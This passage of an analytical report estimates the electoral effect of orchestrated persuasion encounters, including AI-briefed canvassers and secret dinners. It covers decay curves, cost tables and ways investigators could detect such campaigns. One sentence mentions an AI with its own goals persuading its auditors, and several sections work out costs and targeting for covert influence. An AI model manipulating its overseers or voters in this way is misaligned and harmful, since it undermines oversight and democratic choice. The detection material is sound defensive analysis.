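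In their 2025 experiments with British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues found that one set of conversations with GPT-4o retained 36% of its effect after a month, and another retained 42%. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, roughly one-third of the effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on that study.

The longest follow-up is from the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, and 2,782 of them re-rated the same policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

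| AI conversations | Time since conversation | Effect remaining | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 1 month | about 33% | 2.7 weeks |
| British policy issues, 2025 | 1 month | 36% and 42% | 3.0 and 3.5 weeks |
| Social media and mental health | 3 weeks | 60% | 4.1 weeks |
| British policy issues, 2026 | 10 months (median) | 14% | 16 weeks |

It is harder to say how fast the effects of human conversations fade. Deep canvassing still affected attitudes to transgender people and immigrants after three or four months. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* reports a less durable effect on attitudes to criminal justice. Canvassers talked to voters about jails and policing, and half of the conversations discussed racism explicitly. Conversations with and without that discussion both raised support for jailing fewer people. The increase was clear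 after one week, but it held up less well both after voters heard an opposing message and after six months.

### How the choice of curve affects an election estimate

In the table, the half-life measured over ten months is about five times as long as those measured over one month. If decay were exponential, they should all be similar. The studies differ in other ways, but the most likely reason is that decay slows down. If an effect of 12.9 points had kept a half-life of 4.1 weeks, it would have shrunk to about 0.01 points after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points.

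A simple alternative is to assume that a fraction R of the effect lasts and only the rest decays:

**P = R + (1 − R) × 2^(−t/h)**

With R at 14%, the share left in the ten-month follow-up, the rest needs a half-life of 3.3 weeks to match the three-week result from the social-media experiment. The two curves then give very different answers for a distant election. The last two columns assume that a conversation initially shifts support by 5 points:

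| Time until polling day | P, exponential | P, lasting remainder | Points left, exponential | Points left, lasting remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 51% | 51% | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 12 weeks | 13% | 21% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 26 weeks | 1.2% | 14% | 0.06 | 0.7 |

The choice makes almost no difference to the estimate for an election a month away, but for one six months away it changes the estimate about twelvefold, from 6 people in every 10,000 conversations to about 70.

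Velez and colleagues surveyed the people in the social-media experiment several more times, but the results can't show which curve is right. The effect was 0.06 to 0.08 SD between five and eight weeks after the first survey, and 0.03 SD at nine weeks. For nine weeks, the exponential curve predicts 0.04 SD and the other curve predicts 0.05 SD, a difference smaller than the measurement's standard error of 0.04 SD.

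The estimated half-life of advertising effects also depends on the formula used. Hill and colleagues got 11 days when they fitted an exponential curve to the 2000 campaign, and 2 days when they fitted a power function, which falls steeply and then flattens. The flattening curves fitted slightly better. The effects of newspaper opinion pieces seem to fade in a similar way. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that their effects on policy views lasted at least a month, and *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes those effects as halving over ten days and then holding steady.

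The better assumption is therefore that some of the effect lasts, but how much is uncertain, especially for human persuaders. After ten months, 5% of their original effect remained, with an uncertainty interval from zero to about a quarter.

### What repeated encounters add

An organiser could try to outrun the decay by arranging another encounter before the first wears off. Suppose each one adds its full effect, E, to whatever is left of the earlier ones, decay is exponential, and the encounters are one half-life apart. Just after each new encounter, the total approaches:

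**E + E/2 + E/4 + E/8 + … = 2E**

If each encounter shifts the target's opinion by E, and that shift fades with a half-life of h, then the total shift from encounters separated by a gap g can never exceed E ÷ (1 − 2^(−g/h)). With a half-life of four weeks, meeting the target every four weeks for years would never achieve more than twice the effect of meeting them once, and the total would fall back to about E before each new meeting. Weekly meetings would have a ceiling of 6.3E.

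That last figure shows that full addition overstates the effect. If one conversation moves a target by 0.10 SD, weekly conversations would eventually move them by 0.63 SD, but the highest estimate for a new friendship at Sciences Po was about 0.25 SD. If part of each effect never fades, the overestimate is larger still, because the total grows without limit. After a year of weekly meetings, these permanent parts alone would add up to more than seven times the effect of one meeting.

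People who have already heard an argument learn less from hearing it again, and those who were easy to persuade have already shifted their views. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports an experiment in which 2,588 people received either one or three messages about climate change. Three messages persuaded people no more than one did, but the effect lasted longer at first. After a week, 83% of it remained with three messages, compared with 32% with one. After eight weeks, only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded in either case.

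Other evidence on whether repeated exposure has a cumulative effect is mixed. Baum and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second dose of partisan news added less than the first, and another in which repetition added nothing. They tried to measure this themselves, starting with 7,393 people, and concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistically large sample. In the covert campaign on basic income, people who had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as others did not change their opinions any more.

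For the central estimate, analysts should therefore assume that a repeated encounter renews the effect of the first, and count P from the most recent encounter. A reasonable high value is twice the effect of a single encounter. Neither adjustment applies to a lasting relationship, because its E already covers all the meetings.

### What makes an effect last

Psychologists offer one explanation for why some changes of opinion last. People who weigh an argument as they hear it update their overall judgement, and can keep the new judgement after forgetting the argument. People who hardly think about the argument may still repeat it if asked soon enough, but their new opinion lasts only as long as they remember the argument. Hill and colleagues describe an experiment on urban growth in which opinions had largely drifted back after 21 days, except among the few people who most enjoyed thinking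 hard.

The effects of deep canvassing have often lasted, perhaps because it asks voters to do much of the thinking themselves. A result from outside politics is consistent with this. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a reflective conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was just as large two weeks later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found a larger effect after two weeks than immediately, but with only about 50 people. It may also be easier to weaken people's confidence in their views than to strengthen it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that GPT-4 lowered this confidence for up to 21 days but could not raise it.

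A weakness of the explanation is that the AI's effects did not fade faster than the human persuaders' effects. Hackenburg and colleagues might have expected them to, because long, rapid messages from an AI leave people little time to think of objections.

A new friend could also preserve a change of opinion by continuing to supply the arguments and company that produced it. Hill and colleagues make a similar point about advertising, whose short-lived effects can persist for as long as the advertisements keep running. A changed identity might also help, because someone who joins a campaign group and starts to think of themselves as an activist will keep meeting people who agree. This may have happened to the Hong Kong students who returned to march. But none of these experiments isolated the effect of identity on how long an opinion lasts.

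Laboratory researchers have made effects last by having people write out their reactions to a message, or by telling them that their peers found it convincing. An organiser would find these methods hard to use without arousing suspicion.

Opposing messages can erase an effect. They partly erased the effect of the conversations about jails and policing, but support for Miami's anti-discrimination law survived an attack advertisement. Party labels may also erase effects, which would explain why Kalla and Broockman found that the effects of early persuasion have often faded by election day.

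### Values for persistence

For a single conversation or dinner, these are reasonable values of P:

| Time until polling day | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 12 weeks | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 26 weeks | 0 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The low values assume exponential decay with a half-life of 2.7 weeks, the fastest decay in the AI follow-ups. The central values come from the curve with a 14% remainder. The high value at four weeks is the share of the effect that remained six to ten weeks after the Obama campaign's early phone calls. The high value at 26 weeks is the top of the interval from the ten-month follow-up. The high value at 12 weeks is a judgement, roughly halfway between those two.

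An analyst should count decay from when researchers measured E, which was often days or weeks after the encounter. If they measured it one week after the encounter and the election is at 12 weeks, the central curve falls from 84% to 21% between the two, so P is 0.21 ÷ 0.84, or 0.25. Using 0.21 would count the first week's decay twice. The estimates for friendship come from surveys taken after about six months, so P should be close to 1 for as long as the friendship continues.

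The closest comparison for a silent staged scene is a television advertisement, which is also brief and demands little thought. Based on this comparison, P is between zero and 0.10 after six weeks.

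## Calculating low, central and high estimates

Every factor in the estimating formula has a range of values. Multiplying the factors suggests that 200,000 open conversations in an electorate of 10 million would change about 5,500 votes on a ballot measure, and hardly any in a general election between candidates with party labels. Meetings arranged in secret would change far fewer.

### The central case

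Suppose all 10 million people vote in a referendum on which opinion is evenly split, and an organiser sends AI-briefed canvassers to one voter in ten. Round numbers give a quick first answer. If 30% of those targets have the conversation, it raises support by 4 percentage points, half of the change lasts until polling day and spillover multiplies it by 1.2, then:

**0.10 × 0.30 × 4 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.072 points, or about 7,200 votes**

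Three of these values need correcting. The delivery rate for a full conversation is about 20%. The effect of an AI-briefed canvasser is 5 to 6 points, and 5 is the safer choice because campaigns on real ballot measures have averaged only 3.2. Finally, 1.2 is the multiplier for turnout, while the central value for opinions is 1.1. The corrected estimate is:

**0.10 × 0.20 × 5 × 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.055 points, or 5,500 votes**

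The other two values are assumptions about the campaign. Half the effect survives if the typical conversation takes place about four weeks before the vote. The 10% depends on the organiser's budget but is feasible, since the French Socialists knocked on five million doors in 2012.

### The low and high cases

In a general election between candidates with party labels, the low estimate, no effect on vote choice, is also the most likely. Taken literally, Kalla and Broockman's best guess of one voter persuaded in 800 would yield 250 votes from 200,000 conversations. The most optimistic figure they think earlier experiments could support, one in 175, would yield about 1,100. The top of the interval for personal contact alone, 1.7 percentage points, would yield 3,400.

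The high case uses the referendum again, with the high value of every factor and half the electorate targeted. A more extreme case raises delivery to 60% and the effect to 14 points but keeps persistence at one half. The 14 points are movement on a 0–100 scale, measured immediately after paid participants had typed conversations with AI. If this effect shrank in the field as much as the experts consulted by Chen and colleagues expected the effect of advertisements to shrink, 14 points would become 2. The extreme case therefore only shows what someone would have to believe to predict a shift of 3 points.

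| | Low (party labels) | Central (referendum) | High (referendum) | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share targeted | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Delivery rate | 20% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Effect per encounter (points) | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 14 |
| Persistence | — | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Spillover multiplier | — | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Population shift (points)** | **0** | **0.055** | **1.8** | **3.15** |
| Votes switched | 0 | 5,500 | 180,000 | 315,000 |
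| Encounters | 200,000 | 200,000 | 2 million | 3 million |
| Cost at $25 per encounter | $5 million | $5 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Cost per switched vote | — | $910 | $280 | $240 |

The high case is much less likely than any one of its inputs, because four uncertain values would all have to be high at once. For a campaign that targets 10% of voters, using all four high values multiplies the central estimate by 6.5 (2 × 1.5 × 1.6 × 1.36). If the four uncertainties are independent, a combined result about as unlikely as each single high value is only 2.7 times the central estimate:

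**exp √(ln² 2 + ln² 1.5 + ln² 1.6 + ln² 1.36) ≈ 2.7**

That would be about 15,000 votes instead of 36,000. The calculation treats each factor as equally likely to be too high or too low by a given ratio, which is only roughly true.

### What the encounters would cost

The costs in the table assume one paid hour per encounter. Always United's *2026 Canvasser*, a job advertisement for that year's congressional races, offers $25 an hour. ZipRecruiter's *Political Canvassing* (2026) puts the American average at $23.26. At $25, the 300,000 encounters in the round-number calculation would cost $7.5 million.

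An hour is a generous allowance for a doorstep conversation. Always United expects its canvassers to knock on 20 to 40 doors an hour (*Paid Canvasser*). If one door in five leads to a full conversation, finding one takes 8 to 15 minutes, and with a ten-minute talk the total is still less than half an hour. But wages leave out training, supervision and travel, so $25 per conversation is a reasonable round figure. Even at half that price, a switched vote would cost about $450, compared with the $48 to $74 that Chen and colleagues estimated for a chatbot.

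Paying more for skill might not be cost-effective. Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, nearly 12 times the £12 they paid random members of the public, but the canvassers were only about one and a half times as persuasive.

The organiser also has to find staff. Completing the central case's 200,000 one-hour encounters in eight weeks would take 625 people working 40 hours a week, and the high case would take 6,250. A traditional campaign could recruit 625 people. The marketplace where AI agents hire people was much too small in February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar found 12,049 places advertised there, for jobs of every kind, which equalled 6% of the encounters in the central case.

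All of these figures describe open canvassing. A secret campaign could invite all 10 million voters to dinners with strangers and seat a briefed guest beside each person who comes. If 1% signed up, about 44,000 people would come, and about 12,800 of them would hear the subject mentioned. A passing remark has an effect of about 1 point, a fifth of the effect of a full conversation, so after fading and spillover the campaign would change about 70 votes. If each briefed guest were paid for three hours per dinner, each vote would cost about $47,000. If one briefed guest could speak to four targets at the same table, each vote would still cost about $12,000.

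Even if every guest had the full doorstep conversation and nobody minded, the dinners would change only about 1,200 votes, because so few people would accept the invitation.

### Which input matters most

Whether the ballot carries party labels matters more than any other input, because it can reduce the whole estimate to zero. For a referendum, changing one value at a time gives these results:

| Input changed from the central case | Range | Votes switched |
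|---|---|---|
| Share targeted | 1% to 50% | 550 to 27,500 |
| Delivery rate | 15% to 40% | 4,100 to 11,000 |
| Effect per encounter | 3.2 to 7.5 points | 3,500 to 8,300 |
| Persistence after four weeks | 0.36 to 0.8 | 4,000 to 8,800 |
| Time before the vote | 26 weeks to 4 weeks | 1,500 to 5,500 |
| Spillover multiplier | 1.0 to 1.5 | 5,000 to 7,500 |

The share targeted has by far the widest range. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise say that, for digital content, the number of people exposed varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. But reaching more people costs proportionately more, so it does not lower the cost per vote. For a given budget, delivery and timing matter most. A conversation held six months early is worth nearly three-quarters less than one held four weeks before the vote, a bigger loss than AI coaching could plausibly make up.

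The effect may also depend on which side the organiser is on, so an estimate for one side of a referendum can't simply be reused for the other. In their 2026 comparison of AI models, Chen and colleagues found much larger effects when the models argued for a policy than when they argued against it. Velez and colleagues found the opposite in the open conversations about basic income, where supporters moved 0.42 SD against it and opponents moved only 0.22 SD towards it.

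### When the shift could decide an election

Each switched vote changes the margin by two votes, so the 5,500 switches in the central case change it by 11,000. In an electorate of 10 million, that could reverse the result only if the margin was below 0.11 percentage points. The threshold is 3.6 points in the high case and 6.3 points in the extreme case.

The number of conversations needed to change a result depends heavily on the type of election. Joe Biden won Pennsylvania in 2020 by about 80,000 votes, so 40,000 switches would have erased his lead. At the referendum rate of 2.75 lasting switches per 100 conversations, that would take about 1.5 million conversations. At the presidential rate of one per 800, which fits this race better, it would take 32 million, more than twice the state's population. CTC, a group that canvassed in Pennsylvania that year, reports 14,787 conversations in person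 and by phone.

### Common errors in these estimates

The easiest mistake is to discount for delivery twice. For example, the covert chatbot's intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD already includes people who didn't see the subject mentioned, so multiplying it by the 60% who did would wrongly shrink it to 0.020 SD. This mistake can happen when a study reports a single effect for the whole assigned group and, separately, the share reached.

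The opposite mistake is to apply an effect per contact to everyone on the list. Mann and Haenschen reanalysed 240 American turnout experiments in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*. They explain that the two kinds of effect are easy to confuse because researchers usually report the effects of canvassing per person contacted, but those of mail per person assigned. In midterm and presidential elections, canvassing raises turnout by 3.05 points per contact, and letters that apply social pressure raise it by 1.38 points per person mailed. At a contact rate of 25% to 30%, canvassing raises turnout by only 0.8 or 0.9 points per person assigned, which is less than the letters do. The paper mistakenly describes this conversion as dividing by the contact rate, when it requires multiplying.

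An analyst who counts warmer feelings as votes will overestimate the effect. The German meetings between political opponents reduced hostility by 0.28 SD without bringing opinions closer. Using that figure as E in the central case would predict 12,000 to 15,000 switched votes without justification. Analysts can spot this error by checking whether the effect is measured in degrees of warmth, an index of prejudice or points on a preference scale rather than in votes. For example, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a preference scale.

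Large published effects are usually the least precise. In Kalla and Broockman's review, a candidate's visits in one primary have an estimated effect of 42.3 points, with an interval from 5 to 80. A figure may also lack the right comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. Between 24% and 34% did so after talking to a human persuader, so the AI's advantage was about 16.5 points.

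People's Action's summary of its 2020 deep-canvassing experiment reports an effect of 3.1 points on Donald Trump's margin, rising to 8.5 points among independent women. It notes that the overall effect exceeds the 2016 margin in several battleground states. However, the study involved nearly 700 conversations, according to the group's press release, and an effect per conversation can be compared with a state's margin only if canvassers talk to every voter in the state. If they talked to 2% of voters, a 3.1-point effect would change the margin by 0.06 points.

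The central estimate assumes that rival campaigns do not respond. Field experiments include rivals' ordinary activity, since both sides are canvassing the same voters, but they do not measure the effect of rivals' response to the campaign itself. A rival may respond with more canvassing, but because it cannot tell which voters are in the comparison group, the extra canvassing reaches both groups and does not show up in the difference between them. If the other side of the referendum responded with 80% as many equally effective conversations, the net gain in the central case would fall from 5,500 votes to 1,100. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that when both sides have the best AI, the advantage may pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

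### A few officials or jurors

An average across millions of voters is a poor guide when a few people make the decision. Suppose a council is about to reject a housing scheme by four votes to three, and the organiser arranges an encounter with each of the four opponents just before the vote. If each encounter had a 5% chance of changing a vote, the chance of changing at least one would be:

**1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%**

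That is a substantial risk from four encounters, because when a jury must be unanimous, one juror changing their mind can prevent a verdict. The same effect on four ordinary voters would be negligible.

The 5% may be too high, because it comes from a public whose opinions were evenly divided, and an official who has publicly opposed a scheme is probably harder to move. The figure may be too low if the organiser uses threats or favours, which work without changing anyone's opinion. None of the experiments tested officials or jurors. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a related danger, that an AI system with goals of its own might persuade the people responsible for auditing it.

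### Small electorates

Brookings (2016) notes that more is often at stake in low-profile state and local elections than it seems. An organiser can also reach a much larger share of voters in these elections. In an experiment listed in Kalla and Broockman's appendix, a candidate in a county commission primary had 3,227 people to visit and reached 31% of them, or about 1,000. At the central referendum rate, a thousand full conversations would switch about 27 votes and change the margin by about 55. At $25 per conversation, this would cost $25,000, which a local developer could afford. Primaries and many local contests also lack party labels.

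Averages can hide small groups of responsive voters in a large electorate too. Kalla and Broockman report that the groups Working America found through its early experiments remained persuadable until election day.

### Getting supporters to vote

The low case counts only changes of mind, so it leaves out votes gained by getting existing supporters to the polls. If canvassers went to a million supporters in a general election, spoke to 30% of them and raised turnout among that 30% by 3.05 percentage points, the gain would be about 11,000 votes after applying a spillover multiplier of 1.2. That would change the margin as much as the central referendum case does, even though persuasion would probably achieve nothing in a general election.

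Turning out an extra voter would also be cheaper than switching a vote. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cost of Door-to-Door Canvassing Is $19 Per Vote, Research Finds* reports an older estimate of one extra vote for every 14 people contacted, at 12 contacts an hour and $16 an hour. The newer figure of 3.05 percentage points works out to one extra vote per 33 contacts. At $25 an hour and 5 to 12 contacts an hour, each extra vote costs roughly $70 to $160 before counting spillover. Switching votes in the central referendum case costs about $455 per vote added to the margin.

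These gains are less certain than they look, because Mann and Haenschen found only eight canvassing experiments from presidential election years and many of their studies are old. They also found that every tactic they could compare was 33% to 76% less effective in high-interest elections, partly because other groups are contacting the same voters. In quieter elections, canvassing raised turnout by 4.58 points per contact.

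### Hardening views on both sides

If an organiser seats supporters of a housing scheme with other supporters, and opponents with other opponents, average opinion may not change. If each side moved outward by the 0.09 SD that Germany Talks suggests, the two sides would end up 0.18 SD further apart, but the formula would give a population shift of zero. An analyst worried about polarization should therefore estimate the change on each side separately. The harm might be that people become less willing to compromise, which a vote count would not measure.

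### A long campaign that builds friendships

For a lasting friendship, P is close to 1, but few people would form one. If the organiser invited the whole electorate, 1% signed up and 7% of those made a friend they would not otherwise have made, 7,000 friendships would form. With an effect of 5 points and a spillover of 1.1, they would change about 385 votes. The high values give about 3,000 votes.

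If the organiser paid each friend for an hour a week over six months, the 7,000 friendships would cost about $4.6 million, or $12,000 per vote. Introducing pairs of volunteers to each other would cost much less, but nobody would steer their conversations. The estimate also leaves out any political activity that friends take up together. At Sciences Po, friendship made like-minded students much more likely to join the same political association, and a small group of new activists could matter more than a few hundred votes.

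Working America's experience offers some support for long campaigns. According to an article in The Forge, a publication about organising, contacting voters throughout the election cycle, first about a non-electoral issue and later about the election, cost less per vote gained than contacting them only in election season. The organisation ran more than 80 randomised tests that year, though it was judging its own programme. Its canvassers also tell voters which organisation they represent, so the result may not apply to friendships that an organiser arranges in secret.

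## How orchestrated encounters could be detected

A hidden campaign of dinners or friendships would leave little sign in opinion polls, because its likely effects are smaller than polls can measure. Investigators have a better chance of finding the campaign by tracing the money, messages and accounts its organiser needs.

### Why polls are not enough

To tell whether opinion has shifted, a pollster compares two groups, such as voters interviewed before and after a suspected campaign. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the significance level). For a shift of d SD, each group then needs this many people:

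**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²**

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. On a yes-or-no question near an even split, one percentage point is 0.02 SD.

| Shift to detect | Source of the figure | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | Average deep-canvassing conversation | 1,570 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of covert chatbot mentions | 13,600 |
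| 1 point | The same chatbot campaign, yes-or-no question | 39,000 |
| 1.8 points | High estimate for a referendum | 12,100 |
| 0.055 points | Central estimate for a referendum | 13 million |

The last figure is larger than the electorate of 10 million in that example. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect only shifts of about 6 points or more, twice the shift in the extreme case.

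Interviewing the same people twice reduces the number of participants needed to detect a shift, because lasting differences between them cancel out. This is presumably how Velez and colleagues could estimate the covert chatbot's effect to within about 0.035 SD with only 3,160 participants. But an official who becomes suspicious halfway through a campaign has no answers from before it began, unless an existing survey panel was already asked the relevant question.

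Bigger samples don't remove bias either. According to Tadepalli, polls for the 2026 US midterm elections underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. That error is larger than the shift orchestrated encounters would cause in a referendum, even in the extreme case.

Polls also cannot show who caused a shift. In an experiment, researchers assign conversations at random, so they can compare people who had one with people who did not. A secret organiser chooses the targets and keeps the list, so outsiders cannot make that comparison. Voters also follow the news and hear from rival campaigns during the same weeks, which could shift their opinions too.

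### Traces an investigator can look for

| Trace | Who holds the data | What a check involves | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and job offers | Hiring marketplaces, payment firms, people who got an offer | Find out who paid, and whether the employer and the job exist | Market research, mystery shopping, paid canvassing |
| Shared scripts | AI companies, messaging services, people who got a briefing | Collect briefings separately and compare their claims and wording | Talking points that a campaign gives its volunteers |
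| Accounts that set up meetings | Social networks, events sites, email providers | Compare creation dates, locations and advertising payments; phone the supposed host | A new local group that opens several accounts in a week |
| Skewed matches | The dating, friendship or events app | Compare matches with what the app's mix of users would produce | Users' own preferences, or a user base that leans one way |
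| Reports from people hired | The workers, and journalists they talk to | Interview workers separately and ask for messages and receipts | Confidential work for an ordinary client, or a grudge |

A suspicious job offer is often vague about the job. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that drafted emails from a supposed consulting firm to American state officials and policy analysts. The emails flattered the recipients, offered bonuses for easy consulting work, and urged a quick move to a video call. Genuine recruiters usually take longer and give details that a recipient can check, such as a job title, a real vacancy and a normal rate of pay. OpenAI could not tell whether the users had sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone replied.

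Matching text can connect people who appear to be strangers. In one case OpenAI saw a user generate seven posts with a single prompt, then found six of them on X under six different names. This works well for written posts, but a confederate at a dinner speaks, and probably paraphrases, so an investigator would need the briefing, either from the confederate or from the company whose AI wrote it. AI can phrase the same instructions in many ways, so the claims in two briefings, and their order, are better evidence of a common source than the wording.

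Campaigns often create their accounts at about the same time. Six Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets were all created on 14 or 15 October 2025, and their listed managers were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) linked two groups of X accounts partly because both had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

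Sometimes a phone call to a listed member is enough to reveal a fake organisation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it. But a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, so meeting a representative in person does not prove that an organisation is genuine.

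People who took part may not know who hired them. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a research centre that recruited people in Latin America. They apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing that Russian operatives controlled the centre. Such workers can tell an investigator what they did, who contacted them and how they were paid, but they can't name the organiser.

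A single trace is weak evidence, because orchestrated encounters are probably rare. Suppose 10 of a city's 10,000 dinners for strangers are orchestrated, and a check for one trace flags 80% of those and 1% of innocent dinners. It will flag 8 orchestrated dinners and about 100 innocent ones, so about 7% of the flagged dinners will be orchestrated. If an equally accurate check for an unrelated trace is added, about 6 orchestrated dinners and 1 innocent one will be flagged by both. The improvement is smaller when both traces have the same innocent cause. For example, a new charity may have new accounts and give its volunteers a script.

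### How to audit a matching service

An organiser who controlled a friendship or events app could choose who meets whom without hiring anybody. Auditors can check for this from outside by creating pairs of test accounts. The two profiles in each pair have the same age, area and interests, but one is undecided about, say, a local housing scheme and the other supports it. The auditors then record whom the app suggests to each.

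If half the app's local users support the scheme and the app ignores politics, about half the people it suggests to each kind of profile should be supporters. If the app is steering supporters towards undecided people, the undecided profiles will get more of them. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes about 385 independent suggestions for each kind of profile. Suggestions to the same account tend to resemble each other, so auditors should spread the test across many accounts.

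The comparison must allow for who uses the app. Most Germany Talks participants got a like-minded partner because the people who signed up leaned left, so an auditor who knew only that the software was meant to pair opposites might have suspected manipulation. Testing 20 independent political topics at a 5% significance level would also give a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm, so auditors should choose the main topic in advance and repeat any positive result with new accounts.

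Test accounts won't detect an organiser interested in 50 particular people, because that organiser will ignore a newly invented profile. They show auditors the suggestions but not what people say when they meet. They also waste real users' time, so auditors should stop before agreeing to a meeting.

Auditors can run a randomised comparison if the company cooperates or they have a legal right to its data. The app matches a random group of users by a simple public rule, such as distance and free evenings, and matches everyone else as usual. If the usual system sends undecided users to supporters much more often than the simple rule does, the company has to explain why. A few hundred matches in each group would be enough to detect a ten-point difference. Showing that the matches had changed users' opinions would take at least 1,570 people per group, even if the effect were as large as deep canvassing's.

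The organiser might be a customer of an honest company, sending briefed guests to its dinners. Auditors could then look for users who attend unusually often and keep meeting undecided people, though some of these users will simply be sociable. The service may also be entirely fake. OpenAI banned a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency to take money from Indonesian men, with an AI chatbot as its receptionist. An auditor could expose a business like that by asking whether any customer had ever met a match.

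### The Houston rallies of 2016

On 21 May 2016, two groups of protesters faced each other outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston, Texas. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg that ran fake social media accounts, had advertised both protests. Its Facebook page "Heart of Texas" called a noon rally to "Stop Islamization of Texas", and its page "United Muslims of America" called another at the same time and place to "Save Islamic Knowledge". According to *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency* (Hendrix, 2021), the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agency spent $200 and ran everything from its headquarters.

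About 12,000 people saw the advertisement for the anti-Islam rally, Business Insider reports, and about a dozen protesters came. That is about one in a thousand, close to the 0.09% of emailed voters who joined the chatbot study by Velez and colleagues. The counter-protest was much larger, with up to 100 people according to a University of Texas at Austin study described by Hendrix, and about 135 according to one of its organisers, who spoke to the local television station KHOU.

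It is less clear who brought the counter-protesters there. PolitiFact describes them as followers of the United Muslims page. The Texas researchers' interviewees said existing activist networks had turned out in response to the anti-Islam event. If the interviewees are right, the agency got most of its crowd by provoking people who already knew each other, and its direct appeal to the page's hundreds of thousands of followers mostly failed.

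There were clues at the time. The Houston Chronicle noticed that nobody from Heart of Texas came to the group's own rally, and its spokesman had answered the Houston Press by email. Local organisers on both sides could not verify who ran the pages. The Texas researchers found that reporters had concentrated on the conflict and shown little interest in who arranged it.

The link to Russia became public more than a year later, mainly because Facebook had the account records. The company gave the Senate committee 470 accounts and pages, according to Georgetown University's Bridge Initiative, and closed Heart of Texas in September 2017. The Texas Tribune (2017) reported on the advertisements that November, after the committee's chairman released them. Anyone with access to the accounts and advertising payments could have connected the opposing rallies, which looked unrelated from the street.

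Nobody knows whether the rallies changed any opinions. They produced a confrontation and local news coverage, but no survey compared people who saw the confrontation or the coverage with people who saw neither. The hundred or so participants were too few for a poll of a city with more than two million residents to detect a change among them, and most had probably made up their minds before they came. One counter-protester, who learned of the Russian role from a photograph in the New York Times, thought opposing hateful people was worthwhile regardless of who had organized the event.

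Houston was one of several such events. Special counsel Robert Mueller's report, quoted in KUT (2019), traces the agency's rallies back to November 2015 and notes that some drew hundreds of people and others almost nobody. The agency monitored the results closely, so its records might be better evidence of the rallies' effect than any outside study.

Acting on a discovery can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. In 2018 Facebook removed an event page for a protest against white nationalists because one of its organisers was a Russian operative. Hendrix reports that the other organisers were real activists, and that some felt the removal had made it harder for them to organise and speak.

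### What searches for AI persuasion have found

In November 2026, Tadepalli looked for signs that AI persuasion works outside experiments and found almost none. Campaigns in the US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost heavily. A few campaigns had chatbots text voters. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 2 or 3 of every 1,000 targeted.

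The election result is weak evidence. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had worked, Republicans would have outperformed their polls, but Democrats did instead. However, a four-point polling error could easily hide a half-point gain for Republicans. AI-generated advertisements also differ from conversations, so we can learn little about conversations from their failure.

For foreign influence operations, Tadepalli relies on OpenAI's first report, from 2024. None of its five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and rates how far an operation's content spreads beyond its own accounts. Several later operations scored higher. The two most recent appear in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives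 their ratings:

| Operation (date of OpenAI's report) | Breakout rating | Activity offline |
|---|---|---|
| Russian network "Rybar" (February 2026) | 3 | Proposal for local agents and large events in Africa; OpenAI found no sign of them |
| Articles and comments about an alleged cult leader in Argentina (February 2026) | 4 | None confirmed |
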